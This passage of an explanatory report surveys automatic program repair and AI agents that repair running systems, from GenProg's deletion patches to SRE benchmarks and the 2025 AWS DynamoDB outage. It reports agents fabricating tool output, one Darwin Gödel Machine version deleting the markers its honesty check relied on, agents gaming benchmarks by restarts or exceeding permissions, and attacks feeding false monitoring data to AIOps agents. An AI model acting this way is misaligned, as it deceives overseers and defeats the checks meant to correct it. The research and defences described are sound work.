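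So GenProg had correctly repaired 2 defects, not 55. Most of its plausible patches looked complicated but amounted to deleting a piece of code, or making a function return or the program exit early. To make the point, Qi and colleagues built a tool called Kali that can do nothing except remove functionality. On the same 105 defects Kali found plausible patches for 27 and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. (Some bugs really are best fixed by removing code.)

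Deletion does well because of how people write tests. Often a single test exercises a feature, and it is the one that exposes the bug. If a patch removes the feature, or the check that was misfiring, that test passes and no other test depends on what is gone. Several of the patches damaged critical functions in this way:

- libtiff had a faulty check against integer overflow, a kind of arithmetic error that attackers can exploit. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole from 2006 through which a remote attacker could run code of their own.
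- A check in a compiler, fbc, was too strict but did prevent a program from writing past the end of its memory. The patches removed it, and the overflow became possible.
- Patches to the compression program gzip and to PHP impaired ordinary uses, such as decompressing non-zero files.

The patches to the web server lighttpd are more debatable. The server would not start if its configuration file contained an unknown setting, and the patches made it start anyway. Qi and colleagues regard this as a possible benefit, because the server keeps running. But if an administrator misspelled a security setting, the server would run without that protection and give no warning.

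Qi and colleagues found that 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to what the program did, with no bug to fix. This made the re-examination a harder test, but 2 correct repairs is very few even for the remaining 69. Their analysis also casts doubt on an earlier experiment in which developers maintained GenProg's patches as accurately as human ones, and with less effort. If most of the patches had only removed code, there was less to maintain. The developers answered questions about maintenance, and nothing indicates whether any of them thought the patches were wrong.

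### Better tests and wider searches

To see whether better tests would help, Qi and colleagues corrected the faulty scripts, added a test to expose each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the defects, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced no patches.

For a critical function this is an improvement, because an unrepaired bug does less harm than a deleted security check. However, researchers wrote the new tests after studying each wrong patch, and a system that repairs itself overnight has no one to study its patches and write such tests.

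GenProg may also have been searching among the wrong edits. A later tool, SPR, considered a wider range of edits, which included correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects. Only three of those patches were in GenProg's search space. But a wider search also finds more wrong patches that pass the tests. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) reports that the search found 11,325 plausible patches for three defects in libtiff (3,192, 4,525 and 3,608), and that three of these patches were correct.

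With those odds, the tool would rarely find a correct patch if it picked a passing one at random. For the two defects that had a correct patch, however, it ranked a correct one first. Prophet, a system that learns from past human fixes which patches look right, correctly repaired 14 of the 105 defects. The order in which a tool tries its candidates therefore matters a great deal. These figures also suggest that the risk of self-repair grows with the kinds of change a tool may make, regardless of the system's size, because the tool has more ways to pass the tests without fixing the fault.

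### Tests the tool never saw

Qi and colleagues judged patches by reading them. Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (also 2015), measured the damage using two sets of tests, only one of which they gave to the repair tool. A patch that passes the tests the tool was given but fails the others has overfitted, meaning that it fits those tests rather than the task.

Few programs have the two thorough, independent sets of tests that such an experiment needs. Smith and colleagues used homework from an introductory programming class at the University of California, Davis. The students' earlier submissions supplied 998 buggy versions of six small programs. The instructor had written one set of tests from the assignment. The researchers generated most of the other set automatically from a correct solution, to exercise every branch of the code.

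One assignment was to write a program that finds the median of three numbers. A student's version gave the right answer in most cases but returned nothing when the first number was the largest and the second the smallest. GenProg repaired it using the six generated tests, and the patched version passed them all. The instructor's tests showed that the patch had also affected the rest of the program.

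| Input | Correct median | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 6 | 6 | no answer | 6 |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

GenProg's change fixed the program for one ordering of the numbers but broke it for two others. None of the six generated tests used those two orderings, and several contained repeated numbers, which hid the faulty logic. The program's score on the tests available to GenProg rose to 100 percent, but the number of the instructor's seven tests it passed fell from six to five.

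Smith and colleagues made 62,240 repair attempts with each of two tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (another name for RSRepair). The median patch passed every test the tool had used but only 75 percent of the held-out ones. More complete test sets led to better patches. Patches built with the instructor's tests also did much better on held-out tests than patches built with generated tests.

In programs that already worked fairly well, the tools often broke as much as they fixed, which is the most important finding for self-repair. The paper is slightly inconsistent about how bad this was. According to its abstract, the tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them in programs that passed most tests, but according to its results section, they were more likely to make these programs worse. The trend was clearest for TrpAutoRepair, which did more harm to programs that had worked better to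 begin with. A system in daily use passes nearly all its tests, so it falls in the range where these tools did worst.

Where GenProg had found at least three patches for the same bug, the researchers ran them all and took the most common answer. This voting did not work significantly better than a single patch, because the patches were too similar.

People overfit as well: the students could see how many of the instructor's tests they passed but not the tests themselves, and some of their final versions still failed the held-out set. Smith and colleagues concluded that the tools were no worse than these beginners. Being no worse than beginners is a modest standard for software that nobody will review, and the programs were only about 20 lines long. A larger program has more functions that a patch can break, and its tests are usually less complete.

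Smith and colleagues raise the possibility of generating extra tests and treating the unpatched program's answers as correct. In the median example, this would have exposed both new errors, since the old program handled those orderings correctly. The method would help protect functions that nobody has listed, because it needs no description of them. But it can't confirm that the bug is fixed, because the old program's answers are wrong in the cases the bug affects. It would also flag every intended change in behaviour, and someone would have to separate those from the unintended ones.

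### A contest that charged for side effects

In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested automatic repair under more realistic conditions in its Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking tournament between machines with no human help allowed. Each machine found and patched flaws in its own set of programs and attacked the same flaws in its rivals' copies. Seven systems competed in the final in Las Vegas. According to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the final lasted 96 rounds over about nine hours, with nearly $4 million in prizes.

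A program that does nothing is perfectly secure, so a contest that rewarded security alone would have encouraged the kind of deletion that Kali performs. The 2015 qualifying round already guarded against this. *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015), by Trail of Bits, a security company that took part, explains that a machine gained points for each bug it patched but lost points if the patched program worked less well or ran more slowly than the original.

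For the final, the blogger fuzzyll, in *The Only Winning Move*, traced the scoring formula to one of DARPA's brochures:

score = availability × security × evaluation × 100

Availability reflected whether the program still did its job at an acceptable speed, security reflected whether it withstood attacks, and evaluation reflected whether the machine's own attacks worked on others. A 2018 article in a magazine of the computing association USENIX describes how DARPA tested patched programs to check that they kept their original functions, and measured overhead such as extra memory.

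Because the formula multiplies its factors, a gain in one cannot make up for the collapse of another. If a patch raises a program's security factor from 1 to 2 but reduces its availability from 1 to 0.4, the product falls from 1 to 0.8, so leaving the flaw unpatched would have been better. An average of the two factors would have risen from 1 to 1.2.

Rubeus, a machine built by a team from the defence company Raytheon, faced this choice during the final. It patched a flaw that a competitor had found. Computerworld reported that the patch apparently used so much processor time that it slowed down other services on the same server, which it had not modified. Rubeus later removed the patch and stayed vulnerable, apparently because the loss of availability was hurting its score more than the flaw would. It could respond sensibly because the rules measured and penalised that loss.

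DARPA (2016) confirmed Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, as the top-scoring machine. Computerworld noted that Mayhem won despite being out of action for most of the final rounds, and that doing nothing can be a good strategy in such contests while other machines are having problems.

Few companies could copy this scoring, because it relied on thorough tests of what each program was supposed to do. DARPA could prepare those tests because it had commissioned the programs for the contest, but the owner of a 20-year-old payroll system rarely has such tests.

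### The AI Cyber Challenge

According to *SoK* (2026), an analysis of DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build fully autonomous systems that used large language models to find and patch vulnerabilities in real open-source projects written in C and Java. A patch had to stop the original input from triggering the flaw, and the project's functionality tests still had to pass.

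In the contest's final in August 2025, the teams' systems found 54 of the vulnerabilities that the organizers had planted and patched 43 of them. This is a much better record than GenProg's, and it was achieved on large programs that many other systems depend on. But the two figures measure different things, because the 43 patches passed the contest's checks, while GenProg's 55 repairs passed its own. Finding out how many of the 43 changed something else would require comparing the patched projects with their developers' own fixes or running tests written afterwards.

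### Scoring patches by language models

Language models can write repairs that GenProg could not, because they are not limited to reusing code already in the program. Most systems built on them still use tests to decide which patches to keep. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2025) reviewed 66 such systems in *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* and warned against ranking them by their published scores. Systems that report results on the same benchmark may use different versions of it, allow different numbers of attempts, or give the model different amounts of help in locating the fault.

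*Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025) illustrates how much the choice of measure matters. Its authors told each model which function contained the bug and let it write up to 30 patches in most of the experiments. Two of the authors then compared every plausible patch by hand with the developers' fix and accepted it as correct only if it did the same thing. From these counts they calculated two figures:

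repair rate = bugs with a correct patch ÷ all bugs

precision = bugs with a correct patch ÷ bugs with a plausible patch

Precision is a better measure than repair rate of the safety of a system that installs its own patches, although research papers tend to give most attention to the repair rate. Suppose a model finds plausible patches for 50 of 100 bugs and correct patches for 30. Its repair rate is 30 percent and its precision is 60 percent. An operator who relies on the tests sees 50 successful repairs, but 20 of them are wrong. The true number of wrong repairs is probably higher, because a bug counts as correctly patched if any of its plausible patches is correct, whereas a self-repairing system would install only one of them and might choose a wrong one.

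Comparing a patch with the developers' fix also has weaknesses. A bug may have several correct fixes, so a patch can differ from the developers' version without doing any harm, and reviewers have to judge which differences matter. They also need a finished human fix to compare with, which is not available when a live system is repairing a new fault.

*Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey by employees of a technology company in Nanjing, lists three lasting risks of repair by language models: new regressions, overfitting to tests, and empty patches that suppress a symptom without meeting the program's purpose. All three appeared in the experiments of 2015. The survey proposes counting a patch as successful only if it passes both functional and security checks, since an average can hide a disastrous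 result in one of them. DARPA had used similar reasoning ten years earlier when it multiplied the parts of its score.

### Repairing what an earlier change broke

Regressions are a good test of whether a repair tool accounts for side effects, because each one is a side effect of a change. In *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement*, Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) collected 200 confirmed regressions from widely used Java and Python projects. They distinguish three types, only one of which is confined to the code that was changed.

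A local regression breaks the code that the programmer edited. In jsoup, a library for reading web pages, an edit changed closing tags to lower case even when the program was set to preserve capitals. A tag that opened as FOO then never matched its closing tag, so jsoup produced the wrong document structure. Restoring the old line would not have fully fixed the bug, because that line failed under the opposite setting.

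A remote regression occurs when a change to one part of a program breaks another part that nobody edited. This happened in Overthere, a library for running commands on other computers. Two of its functions shared the work of handling special characters. One made some characters safe, and the other identified the characters that the rest of the program still had to handle. A programmer changed the first function so that it also handled the percent sign. Because the two functions were coupled, this change broke the second one, which still reported the percent sign as unhandled. The program therefore treated the percent sign twice and produced garbled commands. Testing only the edited function would not have revealed the fault.

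The third type exposes an old bug that the previous code had hidden. Undoing the change removes the symptom but leaves the bug.

Older repair tools, including GenProg and Kali, fixed none of the Java regressions, while the best language model set-up, a conversation with ChatGPT-4o, fixed 18. The models did better when Ho and colleagues also showed them the change that had caused the regression. With that information, ChatGPT-4o fixed 39 of the 200 Java and Python bugs, 1.6 times as many as the best set-up without it. The information helped the model find the cause, decide how much of the old code to restore, and avoid unnecessary edits.

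ChatGPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably fix more bugs. They should also benefit from having the code's change history, so a self-repairing system that records its own changes is more likely to succeed at its next repair.

That matters because bad repairs can follow one another. Ho and colleagues cite a study of 5,741 bug reports for the Linux kernel, in which about half the bugs were regressions, meaning that human programmers had broken functions that used to work. They cite a similar share for Google's Chromium browser. Another study they cite followed 1,579 Linux regressions across 57 versions. Bugs that belonged to a chain of regressions took 2.4 times as long to fix as isolated ones, and 68 percent of the chains extended across versions. Almost all experiments on automatic repair stop after one patch, so they cannot show how well a program works after a hundred.

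### Tests that reject correct repairs

Tests can reject good patches as well as accept bad ones, as they did in the experiments above. In SWE-bench, a system tries to resolve problems that users reported in open-source projects, and the project's tests are used to check the result. The best system in the original paper solved 1.96 percent of the problems. Lin and colleagues cite 78.4 percent for a much later system, but caution that benchmark versions, tools and checking procedures changed in between.

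In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had screened for fairness. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve. In at least 59.4 percent of them, flawed tests rejected correct solutions. That is 82 problems, or about one in six of the full set. The rest of the set is probably better, because models failed those problems less often. Flawed tests lower scores, but OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which would raise scores.

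A test that rejects correct patches does more harm in a repair loop than in a benchmark, where it makes the score unfair. The loop discards the correct patch and keeps searching until another one passes, and that patch is more likely to be wrong than the one it replaced. Stricter tests are therefore not always safer. Before trusting a repair loop, engineers need to know that its tests accept at least one correct repair as well as reject the wrong ones.

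### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In all these experiments, the repair tool and the program under repair were separate. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, instead presents a coding agent that edits its own code. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine would accept a rewrite only after proving it useful, whereas this agent tries the rewrite and measures the result.

The process starts with a single agent, made up of a language model and the software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. The process changes this software but not the model.

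1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have produced few offspring so far.
2. It uses the agent's records of failed coding tasks to propose an improvement to the agent.
3. The agent makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The new version attempts a set of coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive together with its score.

The archive also keeps weaker versions, because a change that looks useless at first may lead to a better one later. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The changes included better ways to view and edit files, and a step that generated several solutions and chose one. The agents worked in an isolated environment under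 human supervision.

These gains show that an agent can repair and improve its own software over many generations without destroying its ability to work. But selection protected only that ability, by removing agents that could no longer edit code. A separate trial showed what could happen to a function without this protection.

Some agents had falsely claimed to have run tests with a software tool, and had even written output that looked like the tool's. The researchers had the system try to fix this. To measure progress, they wrote a function that checked for special markers, which the agent's software added to the record whenever the agent actually used a tool. They told the system not to change the markers.

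Some versions did make fewer false reports, but one achieved a perfect score by removing the code that printed the markers. Without them, the detection function flagged nothing, although the agent was still making things up. The researchers discovered this when they read the changes, which the system had kept for every version.

This repair scored highest in the trial, but it had disabled the check for the fault it was meant to fix. In the 2012 GenProg trial, the patched PHP had accidentally passed tests it should have failed in a similar way, because GenProg ran the test script on the same copy of PHP it was repairing. Both failures were possible because the repair could change part of the system that tested it. An instruction not to touch the markers did not prevent this, but a record kept by a separate program, outside the files the agent could edit, would have prevented this particular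 kind of tampering.

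## Experiments on AI agents that repair running systems

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents changed isolated copies of their own code, where the only consequence of a bad edit was a lower score. Researchers have also let language-model agents repair running clusters, where every command takes effect immediately. The customers in these experiments are simulated, but the agents use many of the same tools as engineers who run real services.

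### A language model in the control loop

Such an agent goes through the same four steps as the autonomic manager of 2003. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes possible uses for language models at each step. One fault in *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a test environment for these agents, shows how the steps fit together. An imitation social network consists of many small programs, and the one that handles user accounts has the wrong network port in its settings, so requests fail.

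1. *Monitor.* The agent searches the logs, reads measurements such as error rates, and follows individual requests from one program to the next.
2. *Analyse.* It forms a diagnosis, for example that requests are going to the wrong port.
3. *Plan.* It works out which settings to change.
4. *Execute.* It sends the changes through kubectl, the command-line tool for Kubernetes, and checks whether requests now succeed. If they don't, it can try another diagnosis.

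Telford's restart rule matched one event with one action. It could not correct a wrong port unless someone had already written another rule for that fault. An agent with general access to kubectl can put together a repair that nobody listed in advance.

When an AI agent manages a system, engineers no longer have a complete list of the changes it might make. They could use such a list to test every action or prove that none removes a database server, but without it they have to restrict the agent's permissions or check its actions as it works. Agents also differ in how they repair faults. In tests by Clark and colleagues, *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a system of agents built for this work, most often edited settings, while the general coding agents Claude Code and Codex more often restarted programs.

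### Choosing from five actions

A compromise is to let the model choose a repair from a short list. In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave a model five options: restart a service, move work off it, redirect traffic, limit the rate of requests, or restore earlier settings. Their full system, GuardedAct, simulates the action on a simplified replica of the cluster before carrying it out, and refers risky actions to a person. The researchers injected each of five kinds of fault 100 times into a test social network.

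| Who chose the repair | Recovered within 5 minutes | Healthy services harmed | Actions referred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, any command | 64.0% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Scripted rules | 66.0% | 19.8% | 0% |
| Model, five actions | 78.0% | 14.2% | 0% |
| Model, five actions, with simulation | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35% |

The scripted rules did nearly as much harm as the unrestricted model, so a known list of actions is not necessarily safe. The unrestricted model did the most damage when repairing a memory leak, because its restarts disrupted three other services.

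GuardedAct decides whether to act alone by calculating a confidence score:

confidence = 1 − (B ÷ Bmax) × (1 − r)

B is the predicted harm to the target service and the services connected to it, Bmax is the highest B among the candidate actions, and r is a rating from 0 to 1 of how easily someone could reverse the action. GuardedAct acts without asking if the score is at least 0.6. Restoring earlier settings has an r of 0.9, so its score cannot fall below 0.9. GuardedAct will therefore always restore settings without asking, even if the simulation predicts that this will harm every connected service.

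Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 reduced the harm rate from 12 percent to under 2 percent. But recovery fell from 94 to 65 percent, and people had to review 80 percent of the actions instead of 5 percent. These figures come from a small experiment with one application and an unnamed model of about GPT-4's ability, so they are weak evidence about current models.

### AIOpsLab, ITBench and SREGym

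Microsoft's AIOpsLab and IBM's ITBench, both from 2025, start applications on Kubernetes, inject a fault and let an agent try to find and repair it. AIOpsLab accepts a repair if every service is up afterwards, and ITBench accepts it if the alert clears. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) compared 12 such benchmarks with their own and found no check for collateral damage in AIOpsLab or ITBench.

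An agent could also pass without repairing the underlying fault. STRATUS solved nine of ITBench's 18 repair problems, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it solved eight of them by restarting failed programs until the fault disappeared. This worked because the fault injector did not recognize a program after a restart. Restarting a program would not fix a wrong setting or a broken disk. The injectors ran as visible programs in both environments, so an agent could also find one and switch it off.

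SREGym tests AI agents on 90 problems and hides from them the tools that inject the faults. The faults include damaged disk sectors, failing operating-system calls, buggy code, wrong settings and sudden rises in traffic. SREGym can also add noise, which consists of brief, harmless disturbances unrelated to the main fault. A repair passes only if the fault is gone and the system is healthy, which SREGym checks using user requests, running programs and the state of the cluster.

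These checks should catch a repair that breaks a service that customers are using. But Fu and colleagues found that SREGym also has no separate check for collateral damage, so a repair that stopped a nightly backup could still pass.

### Scores in 2026

Clark and colleagues published these results in May 2026. They ran each agent three times on every problem.

| Agent and model | Repaired, no noise | Repaired, with noise | Diagnosed and repaired, no noise | Diagnosed and repaired, with noise |
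|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

Agents have improved quickly. In 2025, using GPT-4o, the agent supplied with AIOpsLab repaired 46.2 percent of the problems, and the agent supplied with ITBench repaired 9.2 percent. STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 repaired 83.3 percent of the 34 problems that SREGym took from those two environments. Models released since then would probably score higher.

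The agents did much worse on 13 problems of kinds missing from the older environments. Without noise, the three stronger agents both diagnosed and repaired 58 to 64 percent of the older problems, but only 15 to 28 percent of the new ones. The figures for the new problems are rough because each agent had only 39 runs on them. Claude Code's score on these problems even rose, from 28 to 49 percent, when noise was present.

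One of the new problems is a metastable failure, in which a system stays overloaded after the original cause has gone. In a hotel booking application, programs' connections time out after 50 milliseconds, and the programs retry up to 30 times. Under heavy traffic, a brief processor slowdown makes every request time out, and the retries then keep the application overloaded. No agent identified both causes of a failure of this kind, the retry settings and the resource limit. It is hard to diagnose because neither would have caused the collapse alone.

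Agents also repaired between 22 and 62 percent of the faults they had misdiagnosed. Sometimes a standard remedy happened to work, and sometimes the agent kept trying until something did. Without noise, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. Each extra attempt could cause a side effect, but the agent's final score does not reflect the difference in attempts.

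### Tests that look for side effects

Incident-Arena, released in autumn 2026, checks what else an AI agent's repair changed. Its 20 tasks use a workplace chat system, an online shop and a business management system. After the agent finishes, the environment measures errors and response times for three minutes while traffic continues. It then restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that protected data are intact and that the agent stayed within its permitted scope. For example, an agent that empties a queue of waiting jobs might restore normal response times but would fail the task.

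Fu and colleagues tested ten combinations of agent and model from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Zhipu. The best combination passed 64.3 percent of its attempts. Failures included wrong diagnoses and incomplete repairs as well as unsafe repairs, so the remaining 35.7 percent does not measure how often repairs caused side effects.

They also cite DBA-Bench, an experiment on live databases in which human administrators made safe repairs in 93.4 percent of scenarios, compared with 17.9 percent for the best automated system. In another experiment they cite, coding agents given incomplete instructions exceeded their permitted limits in 56 to 68 percent of runs.

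*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 tasks in August 2026, giving the agents full administrator access. The agents passed 91.5 percent of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9 percent of those on whether the repair lasted, and 38.9 percent of those on whether they had cleaned up afterwards. These figures come from different sets of checks, so they can be compared only roughly. All 18 combinations left something behind. This matters in a system that repairs itself every day, because each repair has to deal with what earlier ones left.

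A language model also reviewed the 16,511 commands the agents had issued and flagged 27 (about one in 600) as dangerous, including destructive shortcuts. There were 648 planned attempts, so the flagged commands could have affected up to one attempt in 24.

*SRE-Marathon* (2026) measures exposure to harm with a score for intervention risk, and every command that changes the system counts towards it. For certain commands, such as switching a feature on or off, the agent must name an incident it has already reported. This discourages unnecessary changes, but an agent that makes one harmful change could still have a low risk score.

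### How STRATUS prevents a repair from making things worse

STRATUS tries to limit harm during the repair itself. It follows a rule that Chen and colleagues call transactional no-regression: a repair attempt must not leave the system in a worse state than it found it. To apply the rule, the software measures how bad a state is:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

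The weights are positive numbers, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. Each attempt has three stages.

1. STRATUS records the state of the system and its severity.
2. One agent carries out a repair plan of up to 20 commands.
3. If severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. If it has risen, or the system has crashed, a second agent undoes everything and the first can try a different plan.

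STRATUS compares severity only at the end of a repair, so the repair may temporarily make things worse. In one of the paper's examples, moving programs off a machine raises severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the changes. In another, installing a faulty version of a program raises severity from 15 to 30, and undoing the installation brings it back to 15.

The software saves the state of each object before changing it so that it can later undo the changes in reverse order. Kubernetes makes this easier because its controllers work towards a declared target, so restoring the old target usually restores the old state. STRATUS rejects commands it cannot reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

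If severity starts at 15 and nothing but the agent changes the system, severity is never above 15 between attempts, however many the agent makes. This follows because reading the logs does not change severity, a successful attempt leaves it the same or lower, and a failed attempt returns it to its value before that attempt.

The proof relies on three assumptions: only one agent changes the system at a time, undo restores the earlier state exactly, and no attempt exceeds the limit on commands. STRATUS enforces the first with a lock on its own agents, but the lock does not stop a Kubernetes controller or a human engineer from making changes at the same time. An undo could then erase an engineer's correction along with the agent's mistake.

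### Results with and without undo

Chen and colleagues tested the value of undo on AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems, using GPT-4o.

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Retries with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

Retrying helped very little unless the system first returned to its earlier state. Chen and colleagues think that failed attempts made the system progressively harder to repair. The results fit this explanation, but nobody counted the changes each failed repair had made. The exact size of the benefit is also uncertain because there were only 13 problems.

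The advantage seems smaller with newer models. Clark and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the one that built STRATUS, attribute STRATUS's high repair rate with Sonnet 4.6 to undo and retry. But with the same model, Claude Code's repair rate was within three percentage points of STRATUS's, and 15 points higher when there was noise.

The severity formula is a proxy goal and has the weakness that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell described. If a repair frees disk space by turning off backups, and no alert covers the backups, the measured severity falls and STRATUS keeps the change. STRATUS may also accept a repair that does more harm than good, because the formula adds everything together. With equal weights, clearing three alerts on a test server would outweigh breaking one service agreement with a paying customer.

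### Effects outside the cluster

Restoring a cluster does not reverse effects that have already occurred outside it, as Berkeley's undo prototype for e-mail showed. According to *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), if an agent triggers a payment by mistake, the software in charge can do little beyond using a request number to prevent duplicates and taking a compensating action, such as issuing a refund. The paper proposes that outside services let an agent label all the requests belonging to one task, so that the services can reverse them together.

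Few agent systems can currently compensate for effects outside their own records. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) examined public reports on 50 systems for running AI agents. Only three of the 12 research systems had tested such compensation. Two of the other 38 showed something similar, but they only cleaned up their own records after a failed step. Most systems instead try to prevent harm by asking a person for approval or isolating the agent.

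### False monitoring data

All these safeguards depend on accurate information about the system. In *Security in an autonomic computing environment*, Chess, Palmer and White (2003) wrote that an autonomic system must be secure in every configuration it might put itself in, and must withstand false information that might lead it to configure itself insecurely.

The first requirement becomes harder to check as the number of managed variables grows, and an agent that can write its own commands can reach configurations that nobody has considered. The second requirement matters more when nobody is watching. Chess and colleagues warned that an autonomic system should not rely on people noticing strange behaviour. They also noted that ordinary faults are usually independent, while an attacker can choose several that work together.

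*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, is the first security analysis of language-model agents that operate computer systems. They found that manipulated monitoring data could mislead an agent into making harmful repairs. The agent may follow its instructions correctly and still do damage, because it is repairing a problem that does not exist or using a remedy chosen by an attacker.

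Undo offers limited protection against false monitoring data. STRATUS calculates severity partly from this data, so false readings could make a harmful change look like an improvement.

According to The CyberWire's *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), the researchers found that some tools that screen a model's input for malicious instructions did not stop the manipulation. Their own defence, AIOpsShield, reliably blocked the attacks by cleaning the monitoring data before the agent read it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that AIOpsShield did not reduce the agents' normal performance. The same team designed both the attacks and the defence, so independent tests would be useful.

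Restricting what an agent may do helps even when nobody detects the false data, because a misled agent cannot delete backups if a separate system denies it permission. In Incident-Arena, the agents have narrow permissions and can read the monitoring data but not alter it.

### Injected faults and real incidents

A researcher who injects a fault knows what is wrong and that a repair exists. On-call engineers often know neither, and sometimes the right response to an alert is to change nothing. Incident-Arena has no tasks where changing nothing is the right response, so an agent that always finds something to repair could do well in the test and still make needless changes in real use.

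The environments also cover only a small part of what can go wrong. SREGym can inject 47 kinds of fault into 139 services, which gives 3,623 workable fault-service combinations. Pairing these faults within the same application would give more than a million combinations, and combined failures are among the ones agents handle worst. Like the earlier experiments on restarts and live patches, these experiments don't vary the number of managed settings separately.

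Like the auction and e-mail tests, Incident-Arena is also limited in time. It gives an agent an hour and then measures the service for three minutes. Models can also sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and may behave differently outside a test.

Evidence from real use could fill some of these gaps, but little of it comes from controlled comparisons. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud systems, found that the evidence for safeguards such as undoing an agent's actions comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) notes that the figures reported for the open-source tools it reviewed typically come from live use, without a comparison to the same system with the language model turned off. These figures don't show whether the agent helped or the incident was easy to resolve.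 Companies could test this by randomly assigning suitable incidents to the agent or to their existing scripts, then checking both groups for damage several weeks later.

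## Cloud outages in which automatic repair did harm

Companies rarely run controlled comparisons of automatic repair, but the largest cloud providers publish reports on their worst outages. In several of these outages, software meant to keep a service healthy spread a small fault or created a new one. The providers know the most about what happened, but they also have reputations to protect.

One of the best documented of these outages occurred at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, on 19 and 20 October 2025. It began in DynamoDB, a database service that AWS rents to customers and uses in many of its own products.

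### How DynamoDB keeps its addresses current

To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of network addresses. The addresses belong to load balancers, which spread requests across many servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), DynamoDB maintains hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region. These records change often as AWS adds capacity and hardware fails, so software updates them.

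A program called the Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers for each of the service's names and each one's share of traffic. Three programs called Enactors apply the plan in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Each does the same work independently in a different Availability Zone (a separate group of data centres within the region), so that the others can continue if one fails. In terms of IBM's control loop, the Planner monitors, analyses and plans, and the Enactors execute.

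Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, later explained the design in a conference talk, and Kazuya published a machine-made transcript of it as *AWS re:Invent 2025*. An Enactor must hold a lock before it can update a name. If another Enactor has the lock, the first waits and tries again. Other AWS teams keep such locks in DynamoDB, but Howard's team could not, because the Enactors might have to restore DynamoDB. The team stored the locks in Route 53 instead.

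For every plan, the Enactors build a complete new set of records beside the old ones and then switch a single pointer to the new set. To roll back, an operator only has to switch the pointer back. Old sets accumulate, so after applying a plan, an Enactor deletes those that are many generations old.

### How the address record became empty

The failure needed an unlucky sequence of events. The plan numbers below are ones Howard made up for illustration.

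1. An Enactor picks up plan 110 and checks that it is newer than the plan in use. It makes this check only once, before it starts updating names.
2. The Enactor fails to get a lock several times in a row and waits after each failure. Meanwhile, the Planner keeps producing plans.
3. A faster Enactor applies plan 145 to every name and then starts the clean-up.
4. The slow Enactor finally gets the lock for DynamoDB's main regional name and replaces plan 145 with plan 110. Its check is now badly out of date.
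5. The clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is so old, even though it is now the plan in use.

At 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October, DynamoDB's main domain name in the region lost all its addresses. Route 53 was working normally and answered each lookup with an empty list instead of an error. Programs could not open new connections to DynamoDB in the region.

The clean-up process used a plan's age to determine whether it was still needed, which was safe as long as no Enactor fell far behind. In *What caused the large AWS outage?*, Gergely asked why one Enactor had been so slow. Howard's description of the locks partly explains the delay, but he did not explain why the same Enactor kept failing to get them.

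### Why the Enactors could not repair it

The next plan should have restored the addresses within a short time, but a feature meant to make recovery easier prevented this. Whenever an Enactor installs a plan, it also updates a rollback record to point to the plan being replaced. Both changes belong to one transaction, so if one fails, neither takes effect. After the clean-up, there was no current plan for the rollback record to point to. The code could not handle this, so the transaction failed for every Enactor and every later plan. Howard thought that without this flaw the outage would still have been very large, but the system would have recovered quickly.

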